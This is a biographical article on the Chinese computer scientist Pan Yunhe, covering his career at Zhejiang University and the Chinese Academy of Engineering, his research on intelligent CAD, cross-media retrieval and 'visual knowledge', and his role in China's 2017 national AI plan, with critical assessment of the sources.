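# Pan Yunhe: computer scientist, president of Zhejiang University and proponent of China's AI 2.0

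## Education, offices and honours in the official record

Pan Yunhe (潘云鹤, born in Hangzhou on 4 November 1946) is a Chinese computer scientist and university administrator. He trained as an architect, moved into artificial intelligence (AI) as a graduate student in 1978, and became known in China for his work on intelligent computer-aided design (intelligent CAD), in which a program proposes designs as well as drawing them. He was president of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou from 1995 to 2006, then executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), the national academy that elects leading engineers and advises the government, until 2014. Since late 2017 he has headed the expert committee that advises the government on AI.

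Most of the dates in Pan's career come from short biographies published by universities, a museum, a bookseller and a database of Chinese officials. They agree on nearly everything, but four of them probably draw on a single official text, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The University of Macau's *Speaker Profile* and City University of Hong Kong's *潘雲鶴院士* ("Academician Pan Yunhe") contain practically the same Chinese sentence, which calls Pan one of the pioneers of intelligent CAD and computer art in China. English versions of it appear in the Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan* and in the officials' database China Vitae. The shared source hardly matters for his offices, which were public appointments, but it means that the description of Pan as a pioneer probably rests on one judgement rather than four.

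### From architecture to AI

Pan graduated in architecture from Tongji University in Shanghai in 1970. (Tongji's report on a 2020 event, *Seminar held in celebration of 50th anniversary of PAN Yunhe's graduation*, has some of his classmates graduating in 1965, which is more likely the year they enrolled.) The official record has almost nothing on the next eight years. China Vitae's career list goes straight from the 1970 degree to a master's degree in 1981, as do the two university profiles. At the 2020 event, Pan talked about his move from architecture to AI and credited Tongji with a solid foundation for his later work, but the university's report gives no details of where he worked in between.

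In 1978 the computer scientist He Zhijun founded Zhejiang University's computer science department and chose AI as its main field. He Zhijun admitted the university's first graduate students in AI that year, according to People's Daily's *什么？1978年，就有"人工智能专业"了？* (2026) ("What? There was already an AI programme in 1978?"). Pan was one of them, and remembers that there were only five. The field was so new to the public that when Pan entered it, he knew only that it was some new way of applying computers. The article draws on film that Zhejiang University had recently released and on Pan's memory of events almost fifty years earlier, so the figure of five rests on recollection. It is plausible, though, because computer science was still a young university subject. The first department in the United States, at Purdue University, dates from October 1962, as 陈 (2023) notes in *人工智能及其交叉人才培养*, Zhejiang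 University lecture slides on AI education.

The AI those five students would have learned was quite different from what the term suggests now. In 1978 the leading approach was knowledge-based AI, in which people write down facts and rules and the program reasons with them. The benchmarking organisation BenchCouncil lists two standard examples: Dendral, begun at Stanford University in 1965, and R1 (also called XCON), which John McDermott built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978 to configure computer systems. Such a program might have the rule "if the order includes this processor and no suitable power supply, add one", and it chains many rules together to reach an answer. Today's language models use data-driven AI, in which a neural network starts with more or less arbitrary numerical settings and processes a large number of examples. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the settings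 to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. Engineers can read and correct a written rule, but an expert must first put the knowledge into words, which is hard for anything visual. Learning from examples avoids that difficulty but requires a great deal of data and computing power. A Chinese university had little of either in 1978, so for a student in Hangzhou AI meant, in practice, encoding human knowledge by hand.

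Pan received his master's degree, the highest degree listed in any of the biographies, in 1981 and stayed on to teach. China Vitae lists him as a professor from 1981 to 1991, but this must combine several ranks, because City University of Hong Kong gives the normal sequence of lecturer, associate professor and professor. From 1986 to 1988 he was a visiting scholar in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon and at the University of California, Los Angeles. His host was Raj Reddy, a Carnegie Mellon professor who later won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The bookseller Schweitzer's author biography for *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* includes the stay, but the university profiles and China Vitae omit it. The stay does not conflict with his continuous teaching record, because a visiting scholar normally keeps the post at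 home.

According to China Vitae, Pan headed the computer science department from 1991 to 1994 and was a vice-president of the university from 1994 to 1995. He also directed the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and its Institute of Modern Industrial Design, but the biographies don't give dates for either post. He became president of the university in May 1995, fourteen years after his master's degree.

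### President of Zhejiang University, 1995–2006

The main event of Pan's presidency was Zhejiang University's merger with Hangzhou University, Zhejiang Agricultural University and Zhejiang Medical University on 15 September 1998. The State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the merger.

This was in one sense a reunion, since the Worldwide Universities Network's *Zhejiang University* traces all four to the Qiushi Academy, founded in Hangzhou in 1897. By 1948, according to China Daily's *Growth of the university* (2017), Zhejiang University was a comprehensive institution with seven schools and 25 departments. In 1952 the government reorganised higher education across the country on Soviet lines, and faculties that had shared a campus became separate, specialised colleges.

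By the 1980s many Chinese academics thought their universities were too narrow. The historian Wang Gungwu described their argument in *China has chosen a tough bureaucrat to steer Zheijang University's merger*, published in November 1998. Renewed contact with North America and Europe had shown them how few subjects a typical Chinese university taught. Costs were also rising, and fragmented institutions had little bargaining power. But ministries did not want to lose the specialised universities they controlled and had shaped to their own needs, and the government had firmly refused a proposal to reunite Nanjing University with its engineering neighbour. Wang could point to only one merger of major institutions, in Chengdu about four years earlier, and many matters there were still unsettled when he visited.

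Mergers had already taken place in Chengdu, Shanghai, Qingdao, Nanchang and elsewhere before the one in Hangzhou, and by 1998 the authorities had combined 207 institutions into 84. China Daily's *The first large-scale comprehensive university in China* (2020) therefore repeats a common error when it presents the new Zhejiang University as the country's first comprehensive university formed from several smaller ones. The Hangzhou merger stood out for its scale, combining four universities at once into what Times Higher Education reported as the largest university in China.

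The size of the merged university is a little uncertain. Times Higher Education gave at least 30,000 full-time undergraduates, more than 5,000 postgraduates and more than 10,000 staff. Wang gave over 40,000 students, perhaps by including part-time students. Neither gave separate figures for the four universities before the merger, so it is hard to say how much larger the new Zhejiang University was than the old one. Growth after the merger is easier to follow because the China Education and Research Network (CERNET), which links Chinese universities, published figures from 1999 in *China Creating World-Class University* (2001) and later figures, from when Pan was still president, in *浙江大学校园网络建设和信息化成就* ("Achievements of Zhejiang University in campus networking and informatisation").

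| | 1999 | Later in Pan's presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Students | over 30,000 | over 40,000 |
| Master's students | about 3,500 | nearly 11,000 |
| Doctoral students | over 1,500 | nearly 5,000 |
| Staff | about 10,000 | over 8,400 |
| Full professors | over 800 | over 1,000 |
| Members of the two national academies | 13 | 20 |
| Undergraduate majors | 145 | 108 |
| Master's programmes | 192 | 262 |
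| Doctoral programmes | 124 | 179 |

The 1999 text is unclear about whether the 3,500 postgraduates include the doctoral students. The table counts them separately because the two groups add up to 5,000, which matches Times Higher Education's number. On that reading, postgraduates roughly tripled, from 5,000 to about 16,000, and rose from about one in six students to two in five, while undergraduate numbers stayed level or fell. The university was becoming a research university while its staff shrank. The fall in undergraduate majors may mean little, because four universities presumably had duplicate courses to cut.

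Pan may deserve some of the credit for these figures, but they do not show how much, and another president with the same budget might have achieved similar results. Enrolment was rising across Chinese higher education from 1999. Zhejiang University also had unusual amounts of public money. The Ministry of Education and the provincial government promised it 1.4 billion yuan over three years, and it was in the first group of universities chosen for both the 211 Project and the 985 Project, the central government's two schemes for concentrating funds on selected universities.

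The reorganisation shows more of the management's own choices. Administrators regrouped the schools of the four universities into 20, then recruited deans from outside instead of dividing the posts among the old leaderships. *Zhejiang University announces new deans* (Hu, 2001) reports eleven new deans, six of them members of the national academies. The economist Gao Shangquan, who had worked for the State Council for several years, took the School of Management. Li Guojie, a computer scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took information technology and engineering. Officially, according to Hu, the university wanted top talent, but outsiders also had the advantage of not belonging to any of the four old universities.

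Even before the merger took effect, the university had adopted the slogan "four schools merge, the network goes first". It spent tens of millions of yuan on a high-speed network to connect the campuses. The finished backbone was a 54-kilometre fibre ring that served six campuses and every student dormitory. The plan also included distance education and multimedia teaching. CERNET credits the university and not Pan personally, though it is reasonable to guess that, as a computer scientist, he influenced the plan.

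The merged university inherited the Yuquan, Xixi, Huajiachi, Hubin and Zhijiang campuses in Hangzhou and added a new sixth campus, Zijingang. Lehigh University's *Introduction About Zhejiang University* identifies Zijingang as the main campus and Yuquan as the old headquarters and the home of engineering. Hubin, the old medical campus, closed in August 2006, the month Pan's presidency ended. In 1999 the university and the Hangzhou city government founded City College, a separate undergraduate institution that later became Hangzhou City University.

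The stated aim was a "comprehensive, research-oriented and innovative" university. At the time of the merger, Pan told Times Higher Education that the plan was to make Zhejiang a top university in Asia by 2005 and one of the world's best by 2015. He named no measure, so it is impossible to judge strictly whether the university met these targets. Later, while Pan was still president, the university described itself more modestly as having first-rate standing within China and considerable influence abroad, and as still striving for world-class status.

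Wang Gungwu was sceptical from the start. He asked whether so large a merger would raise the quality of education or "simply save the authorities some money". The new university's Communist Party secretary, a senior official who had spent the ten years before the 1997 handover in Hong Kong, was expected to direct it. Wang wondered whether bigger would be better if it required a political manager with little experience of modern universities. He did see the logic of the choice, because four sets of academics would resist one another and a tough political appointee seemed to be China's way of getting such a merger started.

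Officials mostly answered such doubts with assertions. The vice-premier Li Lanqing, who attended the founding ceremony, called the merger a breakthrough in the reform of higher education, and the education minister Chen Zhili said the new money would help make the university one of the world's best. Neither addressed Wang's point about management. Recruiting academic deans was a better response in practice, because it put scholars in charge of the schools whatever the Party secretary's background. The table offers at most partial support for claims about quality, since it shows more doctoral students and more academy members but doesn't measure teaching quality.

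Wang's article does not mention Pan, which may be the most telling thing about it for a biography of him. The president of a Chinese public university works under the leadership of the Party committee, and Wang took it for granted that the committee's secretary would run the merger. The State Council, at a higher level, made the decision to merge. Pan was president of the old university and remained president of the new one for its first eight years, so he helped carry out the merger, but the record does not support crediting him with the decision.

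He continued to do research in these years. Around 2000 he and Zhuang Yueting, another Zhejiang University professor, built up the group that later became the university's *浙江大学跨媒体模型协同计算团队*, a team working on AI across text, images and other media.

### The Chinese Academy of Engineering

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) elected Pan a member in 1997, two years into his presidency of Zhejiang University. According to *Academician of Chinese Academy of Engineering* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the State Council announced the academy's creation in 1993, and the academy gained its first 96 members in 1994, 30 of whom already belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Members of both academies hold the title *yuanshi*, usually translated "academician", and CAE members keep it for life. The Chinese Academy of Sciences defines it as the highest academic title the state confers in science and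 technology.

Existing members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering elect the new ones. According to Wikipedia's *Chinese Academy of Engineering*, the governing body sets the number of places, each specialist division examines the candidates and votes anonymously, and the governing board checks and confirms the result. Elections now take place every two years, but they were annual from 1994 to 1997, so Pan, elected in 1997, was in the fourth intake. His election shows that senior engineers voted for a candidate they could compare with others. None of the biographies gives the grounds for the vote. His work on intelligent CAD is the obvious explanation, but he was also head of a major university by then, and it is impossible to tell how much that office helped.

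Pan joined the academy's leadership in June 2006, but biographies differ on the title. China Vitae, last revised in January 2009, gives "Vice-President", as does the English half of City University of Hong Kong's page. The Chinese half gives *changwu fu yuanzhang*, "executive vice-president", with the rank of a full government minister, from 2006. The University of Macau gives "executive vice-president" from 2006 to 2014. The simplest explanation is that Pan held one office throughout and some English versions dropped *changwu*. No source gives a date for a promotion, and there probably was none. Pan remained president of Zhejiang University until August 2006, apparently for a two-month handover.

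An academy of this kind has several vice-presidents, and *changwu* marks the one who handles day-to-day business under the president, in this case first Xu Kuangdi and then Zhou Ji. Pan was also deputy secretary of the academy's leading Party group, the committee through which the Communist Party directs a state body. The two posts put him close to the centre of an institution whose studies go to the government, but they do not show which studies he started or what he changed. The University of Macau's profile lists smart cities and "knowledge centres" among Pan's later research subjects. Both fit the academy's advisory work, but the profile does not date them or describe Pan's part in them.

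Pan was an alternate (non-voting) member of the Communist Party's Central Committee from 2007 to 2012. From 2013 to 2018, he chaired the foreign affairs committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory assembly.

He has also sat on the State Council's Academic Degrees Committee, which oversees the country's degree system. He has been president of the China Association of Inventions, chair and later honorary chair of the China Society of Image and Graphics, and head of an alliance for innovation in industrial design. He took on the AI advisory posts after leaving the academy's leadership.

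Prizes are the least well documented part of the record. City University of Hong Kong credits Pan with 12 national, provincial and ministerial awards for scientific and technological progress and more than 300 papers, and the University of Macau and the Computer History Museum both mention national awards. None of the three identifies a prize, its year or the work it rewarded. The 1997 election is therefore the only major honour with a firm date and a known awarding body. The closest the biographies come to a specific achievement is a program for designing textile patterns, which China Vitae says earned "remarkable profits" for the textile industry, without giving a figure.

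## Research on design, images and knowledge

Pan's research began with a mismatch between the AI programs of the 1980s, which mostly applied rules to statements, and the way designers work. A designer planning a carpet or a building pictures it, moves the parts around in the mind and judges whether the result looks right. The Chinese term for this is *xingxiang siwei* (形象思维), "thinking in images". In *Simulation of Thinking in Images in Pattern Design*, Jian, Li and Pan (1999) argued that design also draws on association, instinct and inspiration, and that traditional AI methods could not fully solve design problems.

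Pan argued in a 1991 paper on models of mental imagery, and again in *Multiple Knowledge Representation of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that machines should compute with images as well as words. Psychologists had concluded in the 1970s that people may store information both as words and as mental pictures. Pan added that many statements do not follow from other statements and have to come from a picture. To take an example that is not Pan's, few people have memorized how many windows their home has, but most can work it out by picturing the rooms one at a time.

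Some of the evidence for mental pictures came from Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took longer to answer when the difference in angle was greater, as if they were turning a picture in the mind. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that a mind working only with statements could produce the same delays. The dispute matters less for engineering, because a program may do better with shapes than with sentences however people think.

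### Qian Xuesen's letter

In 1991 Pan received a three-page letter about his work from Qian Xuesen (1911–2009), one of the most revered scientists in China. Qian, an aerodynamicist, had studied at the California Institute of Technology under Theodore von Kármán, and a formula for high-speed flight is named after both men. The United States held Qian under house arrest for five years before he returned to China in 1955, according to ScienceNet's *目光交汇之处，我们该向钱学森学什么？* (2026) ("Where gazes meet, what should we learn from Qian Xuesen?"). He then led the development of China's missiles, rockets and satellites.

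Qian wrote that computers could only calculate and were utterly stupid, and that the task was to find a breakthrough. "You have pointed out the breakthrough, and that is remarkable!" he told Pan. People's Daily, which printed the passage in 2026, explains that the breakthrough was to use thinking in images to make up for what logical reasoning lacks.

Qian's praise carried weight because of his standing, but he also had his own views on the subject. In 1990 he had told a seminar that AI researchers were still handling very simple problems, and that the way forward was to combine people with machines. He had also founded a field he called noetic science, the study of thinking, including thinking in images. Lu (2002), in *钱学森与思维科学* ("Qian Xuesen and Noetic Science"), describes it as one of eleven branches in Qian's scheme of modern science. Pan's work therefore supported a programme that Qian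 was already promoting. The letter shows that the idea had persuaded a very influential reader, but the passage in People's Daily mentions no program or test.

### A program for designing patterns

City University of Hong Kong credits Pan with intelligent CAD systems for building layouts, pipelines and advertisements. His best-documented system creates decorative patterns, and he and his colleagues published papers on several versions of it. The most detailed paper is by Zhang, Lu and Pan (2001), *基于特征线段综合的图案元素生成* ("Generating pattern elements by synthesis of feature lines").

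An artist first draws the basic motifs, called elements, in a graphics program or on paper. A library stores each element as an outline or a grid of pixels. The user then defines "layout knowledge", which governs how the elements fit together, and can also enlarge, shrink, rotate or skew them. The program generates a pattern from the library and the layout knowledge.

*立体感图案智能CAD的原理* ("Principles of intelligent CAD for patterns with a three-dimensional look") compares this last step to producing a sentence from a grammar. A pattern consists of sub-patterns, a sub-pattern of elements and an element of strokes, and the program forms each by inference. The grammar is "fuzzy", which normally means that a rule can apply partly. In an example that is not from the paper, a scarf might have the rule "a border is a corner, a repeated unit and another corner". A second rule could make the unit a flower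 with two leaves, and a third could set the preference for a curled leaf over a straight one at 0.8. Replacing the flower with a bird would give a new scarf with the same structure.

Such rules can only rearrange what is already in the library. To create new elements, Pan proposed "synthesis reasoning" and published its theory in 1996. It derives a new thing from old things, much as ordinary reasoning derives a new judgement from old ones. Each source has a set of parts, a structure that arranges them and an "influence field" that sets how strongly each part and the structure affect the result. If every source has *n* parts, the possible results form a space with *n* + 1 layers, one for each part and one for the structure. Choosing a position in every layer determines the new object.

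Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this by blending two faces, each divided into nine parts. A weight of 1 copies a part from the first face, a weight of 0 copies it from the second, and values in between mix the two. In their example both eyes have a weight of 1, the ears 0.8, the hair and nose 0.6, the mouth and eyebrows 0.4, and the rest of the face 0.2.

Drawing the elements took far longer than defining layouts or generating patterns. The team wanted patterns in the style of the Dunhuang caves in north-west China, where 492 caves span nine historical periods. An artist would have had to draw ceilings, borders, robes, haloes and much else, and redraw each figure for every pose. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the user draw matching lines on two existing images with a mouse, for example along the outline of an arm in each. For every point in the new image, the program measures the point's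 position along the line and its distance from it. It then takes the pixel in the same relative position beside the matching line in the source image.

When there are several lines, the program finds a source pixel for each and takes a weighted average of the shifts. The weight of each line is (length^*p* / (*a* + distance))^*b*, where distance is measured from the point to the line. A small *a* holds points on a line firmly in place, a large *b* makes the nearest line dominate, and a *p* above zero gives longer lines more weight. This is essentially the image-morphing method that Thaddeus Beier and Shawn Neely published in 1992, so Zhang and colleagues' contribution was applying it to pattern design. They blended a parasol-tree leaf with a ginkgo leaf to make a new leaf. They also generated a whole downward sweep of the arm from the arms of two flying figures in the Dunhuang style.

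The same principle can produce layouts. *基于综合推理的构图知识生成模型* ("A model for generating layout knowledge by synthesis reasoning") describes combining existing layouts into new ones, so that the program has more layouts to work with than the user has entered.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that reducing a part to a few lines discards some of the image, that the result depends heavily on how well the user draws the lines, and that their model of reasoning was still too simple. They did not explain how the program chose colours, name a factory that used it, or measure the time it saved.

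This leaves the "remarkable profits" that China Vitae attributes to the textile-pattern system without support. In 2001 Zhang and colleagues still wrote of the great market potential of such systems, which would be odd if one had already earned large sums, though the biography may refer to an earlier program. Pan's share of the work is also hard to determine. He alone wrote the 1991 and 1996 papers that set out the theory, but the first author in 2001 was Zhang Lingli, a master's student, and Pan was third. Such papers are good evidence of his ideas but much weaker evidence of who built the software.

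Fang, Zhang and Chen (2004) took a different approach in *Modeling of Case Based Pattern Design*. They started from complete designs, separated the structure of each from its motifs, and filled the structure with new motifs. They found that this worked well for standardised patterns and series of related patterns. It would presumably be less useful for a pattern with no close precedent, where synthesis reasoning had more to offer.

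Pan also worked on preserving cultural heritage digitally. City University of Hong Kong lists books that he wrote or co-wrote on this subject and on computational Chinese painting and calligraphy. The Computer History Museum also lists digital libraries among his areas of work. A related problem in such libraries is that pictures, texts and recordings of the same thing may not be connected.

### Finding a text with an image

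Ordinary search engines of the 2000s found pictures by the words around them. In cross-media retrieval, the query and the results can be different kinds of media, so a photograph of a tiger might bring up an article about tigers or a recording of a roar. This is difficult because computers represent photographs by features such as colour and texture, and texts by their words, and there is no direct way to compare the two.

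Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2008), in *Harmonizing Hierarchical Manifolds for Multimedia Document Semantics Understanding and Cross-Media Retrieval*, got round this by using documents as a bridge. They treat a photograph, a text and a recording that carry the same meaning as one "multimedia document". Their method has several stages:

1. For each medium separately, the program builds a "Laplacian" space. In the standard version of this technique, it links each item to its most similar neighbours and then chooses positions *y* that make the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖² over all linked pairs as small as possible, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Constraints stop every item from landing on the same spot.
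2. The program then builds a graph of whole documents, and the characteristics of individual items spread along its links. Two documents with similar photographs can end up close together even if their texts have few words in common.
3. From this graph the program constructs a single semantic space for all the documents. A query image leads to nearby documents, and the program can return the texts or sounds in them.
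4. The user can mark results as right or wrong, and the program uses these judgements to improve the search.

The abstract reports that experiments showed the approach to be effective, but it doesn't name a test collection or give scores that would show how large the improvement was. Pan was the last of the four authors, which again is little indication of his share of the work.

The method dates from before large neural networks became the standard approach to the task. Later multimodal models learn a shared space directly from very large numbers of matched examples, such as images with captions, by moving matching items together and mismatched ones apart. *Hyperbolic Gramian Volumes for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) extends this approach from pairs to sets of three. The goal is still one space for several media, but training has largely replaced the hand-designed graphs. The broader idea,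 cross-media intelligence, later became one of China's national research directions.

### Visual knowledge

In 2019 Pan gave his long-standing interest in mental imagery a new name, "visual knowledge". The term means knowledge that a machine stores as shapes, spatial relations and movements, in a form that people can inspect. Pan first divided it into visual concepts, visual propositions and visual narratives. *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (Wang, Yang and Pan, 2024) divides it into concepts, relations, operations and reasoning.

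A visual concept consists of a prototype and a scope. The prototypes of an apple are typical apples, perhaps a round red one and a green one, and the scope is how far something can differ from them and still be an apple. A program that has only prototypes assigns an object *x* to the category *c* whose prototype *p*_c is nearest. If it knows only apples, pears and watermelons, it will have to call a tennis ball one of the three. To include scope, the program must also model how the members of each category vary, written *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of seeing an object like *x* in category *c*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each category:

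*p*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c*) *p*(*x* | *c*) / Σₖ *p*(*k*) *p*(*x* | *k*)

For the tennis ball, *p*(*x* | *c*) would be low for every fruit, so the program could take this as a sign that the ball is none of them. But Wang and colleagues say visual knowledge is difficult to build, partly because modelling all the variation within a category is harder than finding a boundary between categories.

Relations connect concepts in space, time, meaning, function or cause. For example, the core is at the centre of the apple, and a knife can cut it. Operations change things, for instance by taking an object apart, bending it or predicting where it will fall. In one of the paper's examples, apples replace the wheels of a car, which is similar to what the pattern program did with motifs. Reasoning combines all of these to solve a problem.

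Wang and colleagues base the theory on psychology. The experiments on mental rotation are solid evidence. They also claim, though the theory does not depend on it, that the brain processes images 60,000 times faster than text, a figure that has circulated in marketing for years with no traceable experiment behind it.

Pan's 2020 paper combines visual knowledge with two existing forms of knowledge, knowledge graphs and deep neural networks, in what he calls "multiple knowledge representation". A knowledge graph records facts as named relations between named things, while a deep neural network stores knowledge across its numerical parameters. Pan uses the example of a cat to show how they differ.

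| Form | What it holds about a cat | What it suits | Human counterpart, according to Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Its place among related species | Looking up facts and reasoning with symbols | Memory for meanings |
| Visual knowledge | Its form, structure and movement | Working out changes in space and time | Memory for scenes |
| Neural network | An abstraction from pictures with and without cats | Classifying images | Short-term perceptual memory |

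The links between the forms matter most. A program can reconstruct a three-dimensional cat from photographs taken at different angles. It can then move the model and project it back into two dimensions to produce many new pictures for training the neural network. Because the knowledge graph places tigers and leopards in the cat family, the program can also adapt the cat model to make a tiger, even with few or no pictures of tigers. The paper clearly proposes a way of learning from little data, but it is a two-page comment and does not test the idea.

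### Large models and the case for visual knowledge

Pan complained in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) that deep neural networks were "hard to explain and generalize", and visual knowledge was meant to help with both problems. Results since then have cast doubt on the stronger claim that neural networks need such additions to progress. Wang and colleagues themselves point to the Segment Anything Model, which learned from more than a billion outlined regions in over 11 million photographs and can pick out objects in many kinds of image without retraining. They also argue that neural networks are poorly suited to reasoning with symbols, but models trained mostly on data have since become very good at mathematics and programming, which consist largely of such reasoning.

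The explicit methods in their review have a weaker record. Capsule networks, which represent the position and orientation of each part of an object, were impressive in theory but less practical in applications. One program analyses images through a hierarchy of concepts that people have to supply. Scene graphs, which record relations such as "boy rides bicycle", require expensive labelling by hand. Both have the Dunhuang bottleneck, because someone has to enter the knowledge. Pan had drawn the same lesson in 2016 from Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, and concluded that machines should acquire knowledge automatically from their environment.

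Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge the "tremendous success" of large models and propose using large-scale statistical learning to build visual knowledge. This is a considerable change, since the theory began with what neural networks lacked. Some of the work they review already takes a similar approach. One classifier learns prototypes and scopes from data and did well on both familiar and unfamiliar categories. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as millions of small, soft-edged blobs. This provides the explicit geometry Pan wanted, but a computer fits it to photographs, so nobody has to describe the scene.

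The remaining case for visual knowledge rests on the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues list, including opacity, invented content and a heavy need for data and computing power. These are real problems, but their paper is a review and does not test whether visual knowledge would reduce them in a large model. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that explicit knowledge is useful for some tasks, such as pattern design. Shang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Augmented Agentic Systems for Traditional Costume Pattern Design*, found generative AI still limited where a design must respect symbolic meanings, precise composition and the constraints of a craft. Their system retrieves knowledge to guide the design, but it runs on a large language model.

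## AI 2.0 and the 2017 national plan

Around 2016, Pan's hope of combining written knowledge with learning from data became part of a proposal for national policy. The proposal concerned "AI 2.0", his name for a new stage of AI shaped by the internet, sensors, big data and new social demands. The CAE examined the idea in a large study, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

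The biography Schweitzer prints with Pan's 2026 book describes him as the proposer and leader of the CAE study and credits him with a "pivotal role" in drafting the 2017 plan. His leadership of the study is credible, but the claim about the drafting calls for more caution because the book is a product of the study and publishers tend to play up their authors' importance.

### From proposal to plan

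The government was already interested in AI when the CAE made its proposal. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) lists several earlier plans. Made in China 2025, from May 2015, covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing, and a three-year programme from May 2016 aimed to build an AI industry by 2018. Li Yanhong, head of the search company Baidu, called for a national "China Brain" programme as early as 2015, and Kania thinks later policy may partly reflect such lobbying.

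In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, according to Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*.

In July 2016, Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the CAE, and a group of fellow academicians proposed a major national research programme in AI. Li Meng, the vice-minister of science and technology, said at a briefing on 21 July 2017 that the leadership had quickly accepted the idea and decided to write a national plan as well (transcript in State Council Information Office, 2017).

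Pan's paper *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* appeared on 28 December 2016 in *Engineering*, the CAE's journal. In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 to its list of "megaprojects", large research programmes with substantial central funding, bringing the total to 16. On 29 June Pan spoke about China's new generation of AI at a congress in Tianjin (Liu 2017, *How does AI reshape the world?*). The State Council released the national plan on 20 July, and the science ministry announced the Strategic Advisory Committee, headed by Pan, on 15 November.

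Going by Li Meng's account, the leadership had probably decided to write a plan months before Pan's paper came out. If so, the paper cannot have prompted the decision. It is more useful as a public record of the ideas the CAE was giving the government.

### The argument for AI 2.0

Pan began with three setbacks in the history of AI. In 1973 a British report by James Lighthill found much of the field's progress disappointing and recommended ending research on robots. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began work on a "fifth-generation" computer, which was to reason with 1,000 processing units in parallel. It had spent 850 million dollars by 1992 without solving the main technical problems. Cyc, the attempt to write down common sense by hand, began to decline in the late 1990s as search engines and big data overtook it. (Pan attributes Cyc to Stanford University, but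 it began at a research consortium in Texas.)

He concluded from all three that AI had failed when it did not fit its "information environment", roughly the data, networks and devices of the time. He also thought that this environment and the social goals that come with it always drive AI more strongly than research does.

Cyc fits the theory well, since getting knowledge from the web took much less work than typing it in. The other two cases fit less well. Pan comments on the Lighthill report that AI was still in its infancy, and his lesson from Japan is that software and innovation should lead, with hardware in support. Neither point has much to do with the information environment. The history is therefore weak support for a general law, but building a national programme around the data and networks that China already had was still sensible advice.

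Pan then described four outside changes that he believed were creating a new stage of AI. Phones, sensors and wearable devices had added a third space, cyberspace, to the physical world and human society. Demand for AI was coming less from academic curiosity and more from cities, hospitals, factories and transport. The goal was shifting from imitating human intelligence in a computer to building systems in which people, machines and networks work together. Data had become far more plentiful and varied, which he thought would challenge the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The shift in goals is an odd item on a list of outside changes, because researchers largely choose their field's goals.

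From these changes Pan derived five directions for research in China:

- Big-data intelligence turns data into knowledge and knowledge into action. For example, DeepMind's software controlled 120 variables in a Google data centre, including fans, cooling and windows, and improved its power efficiency by 15%.
- Internet crowd intelligence combines the efforts of many people online. In the game EyeWire, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in images of nerve tissue from the retina to help scientists trace its connections.
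- Cross-media intelligence extends the idea behind Pan's retrieval research from searching across media to learning and reasoning across them. A program that watches a video and writes a description of it is a simple case.
- Human-machine hybrid intelligence joins a person and a machine so that they achieve more together than separately, as in operations that a surgeon and a robot perform jointly.
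- Autonomous systems are machines that can work without constant human control, such as driverless vehicles. Pan preferred them to robots that imitate animals or people, most of which had failed in practice. He cited the US military's return to unmanned vehicles after trials of a four-legged "mechanical mule".

The paper is a quick survey, and its figures should be read with some caution. Pan put the data centre savings at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than Google's annual revenue at the time. He presumably meant hundreds of millions.

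Parts of the list reflect Pan's own career. He credited the idea of cross-media computing to "Chinese scientists" and cited the 2008 retrieval paper he co-wrote. He also wanted AI 2.0 to build on innovative design, digital libraries and knowledge centres, all subjects he had worked on. Crowd intelligence and driverless vehicles are further from his research, so colleagues in the CAE study probably contributed more to those parts.

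He based his case for acting soon mostly on demand. More than 330 Chinese cities were building "intelligent city" systems, in a market worth over 80 billion yuan, and industrial robot sales had risen 54% in 2014 to 56,000.

### What the plan kept and what it added

All five directions appear near the start of the 2017 plan, in a list of the main focuses of AI development. The wording in the second column comes from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

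| Pan's paper, 2016 | The plan, 2017 | Examples of research in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Big data-driven cognitive learning | Getting from data to knowledge, and from knowledge to decisions |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Swarm integrated intelligence | Organising and rewarding large groups that work together online |
| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-media collaborative processing | Reasoning across media, and sensing beyond human vision |
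| Human-machine hybrid intelligence | Man-machine collaboration–strengthened intelligence | Systems with a human "in the loop" |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous intelligent systems | Driverless vehicles and ships, robots and unmanned workshops |

Translation makes the two lists look less alike than they are. "Crowd" and "swarm" both translate the Chinese word *qunti*. DigiChina translates *zhishi xuexi* as "cognitive learning", but the phrase means "knowledge learning", which is closer to Pan's idea of turning data into knowledge.

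Li Meng's briefing comes even closer to Pan's paper. A journalist asked how the new generation of AI differed from the old, and Li Meng listed five changes:

1. from knowledge that people write down to knowledge learned from big data
2. from handling each medium separately to learning and reasoning across media
3. from intelligent machines to close collaboration between people and machines
4. from individual intelligence to crowd intelligence
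5. from humanlike robots to a wider range of autonomous systems

Pan's paper contains essentially the same five. Li Meng also spoke of AI that could read, manage and recombine human knowledge, which is almost exactly Pan's phrase. The overlap is too great to be a coincidence, so either the ministry used Pan's paper or the ministry and Pan both drew on the same CAE documents.

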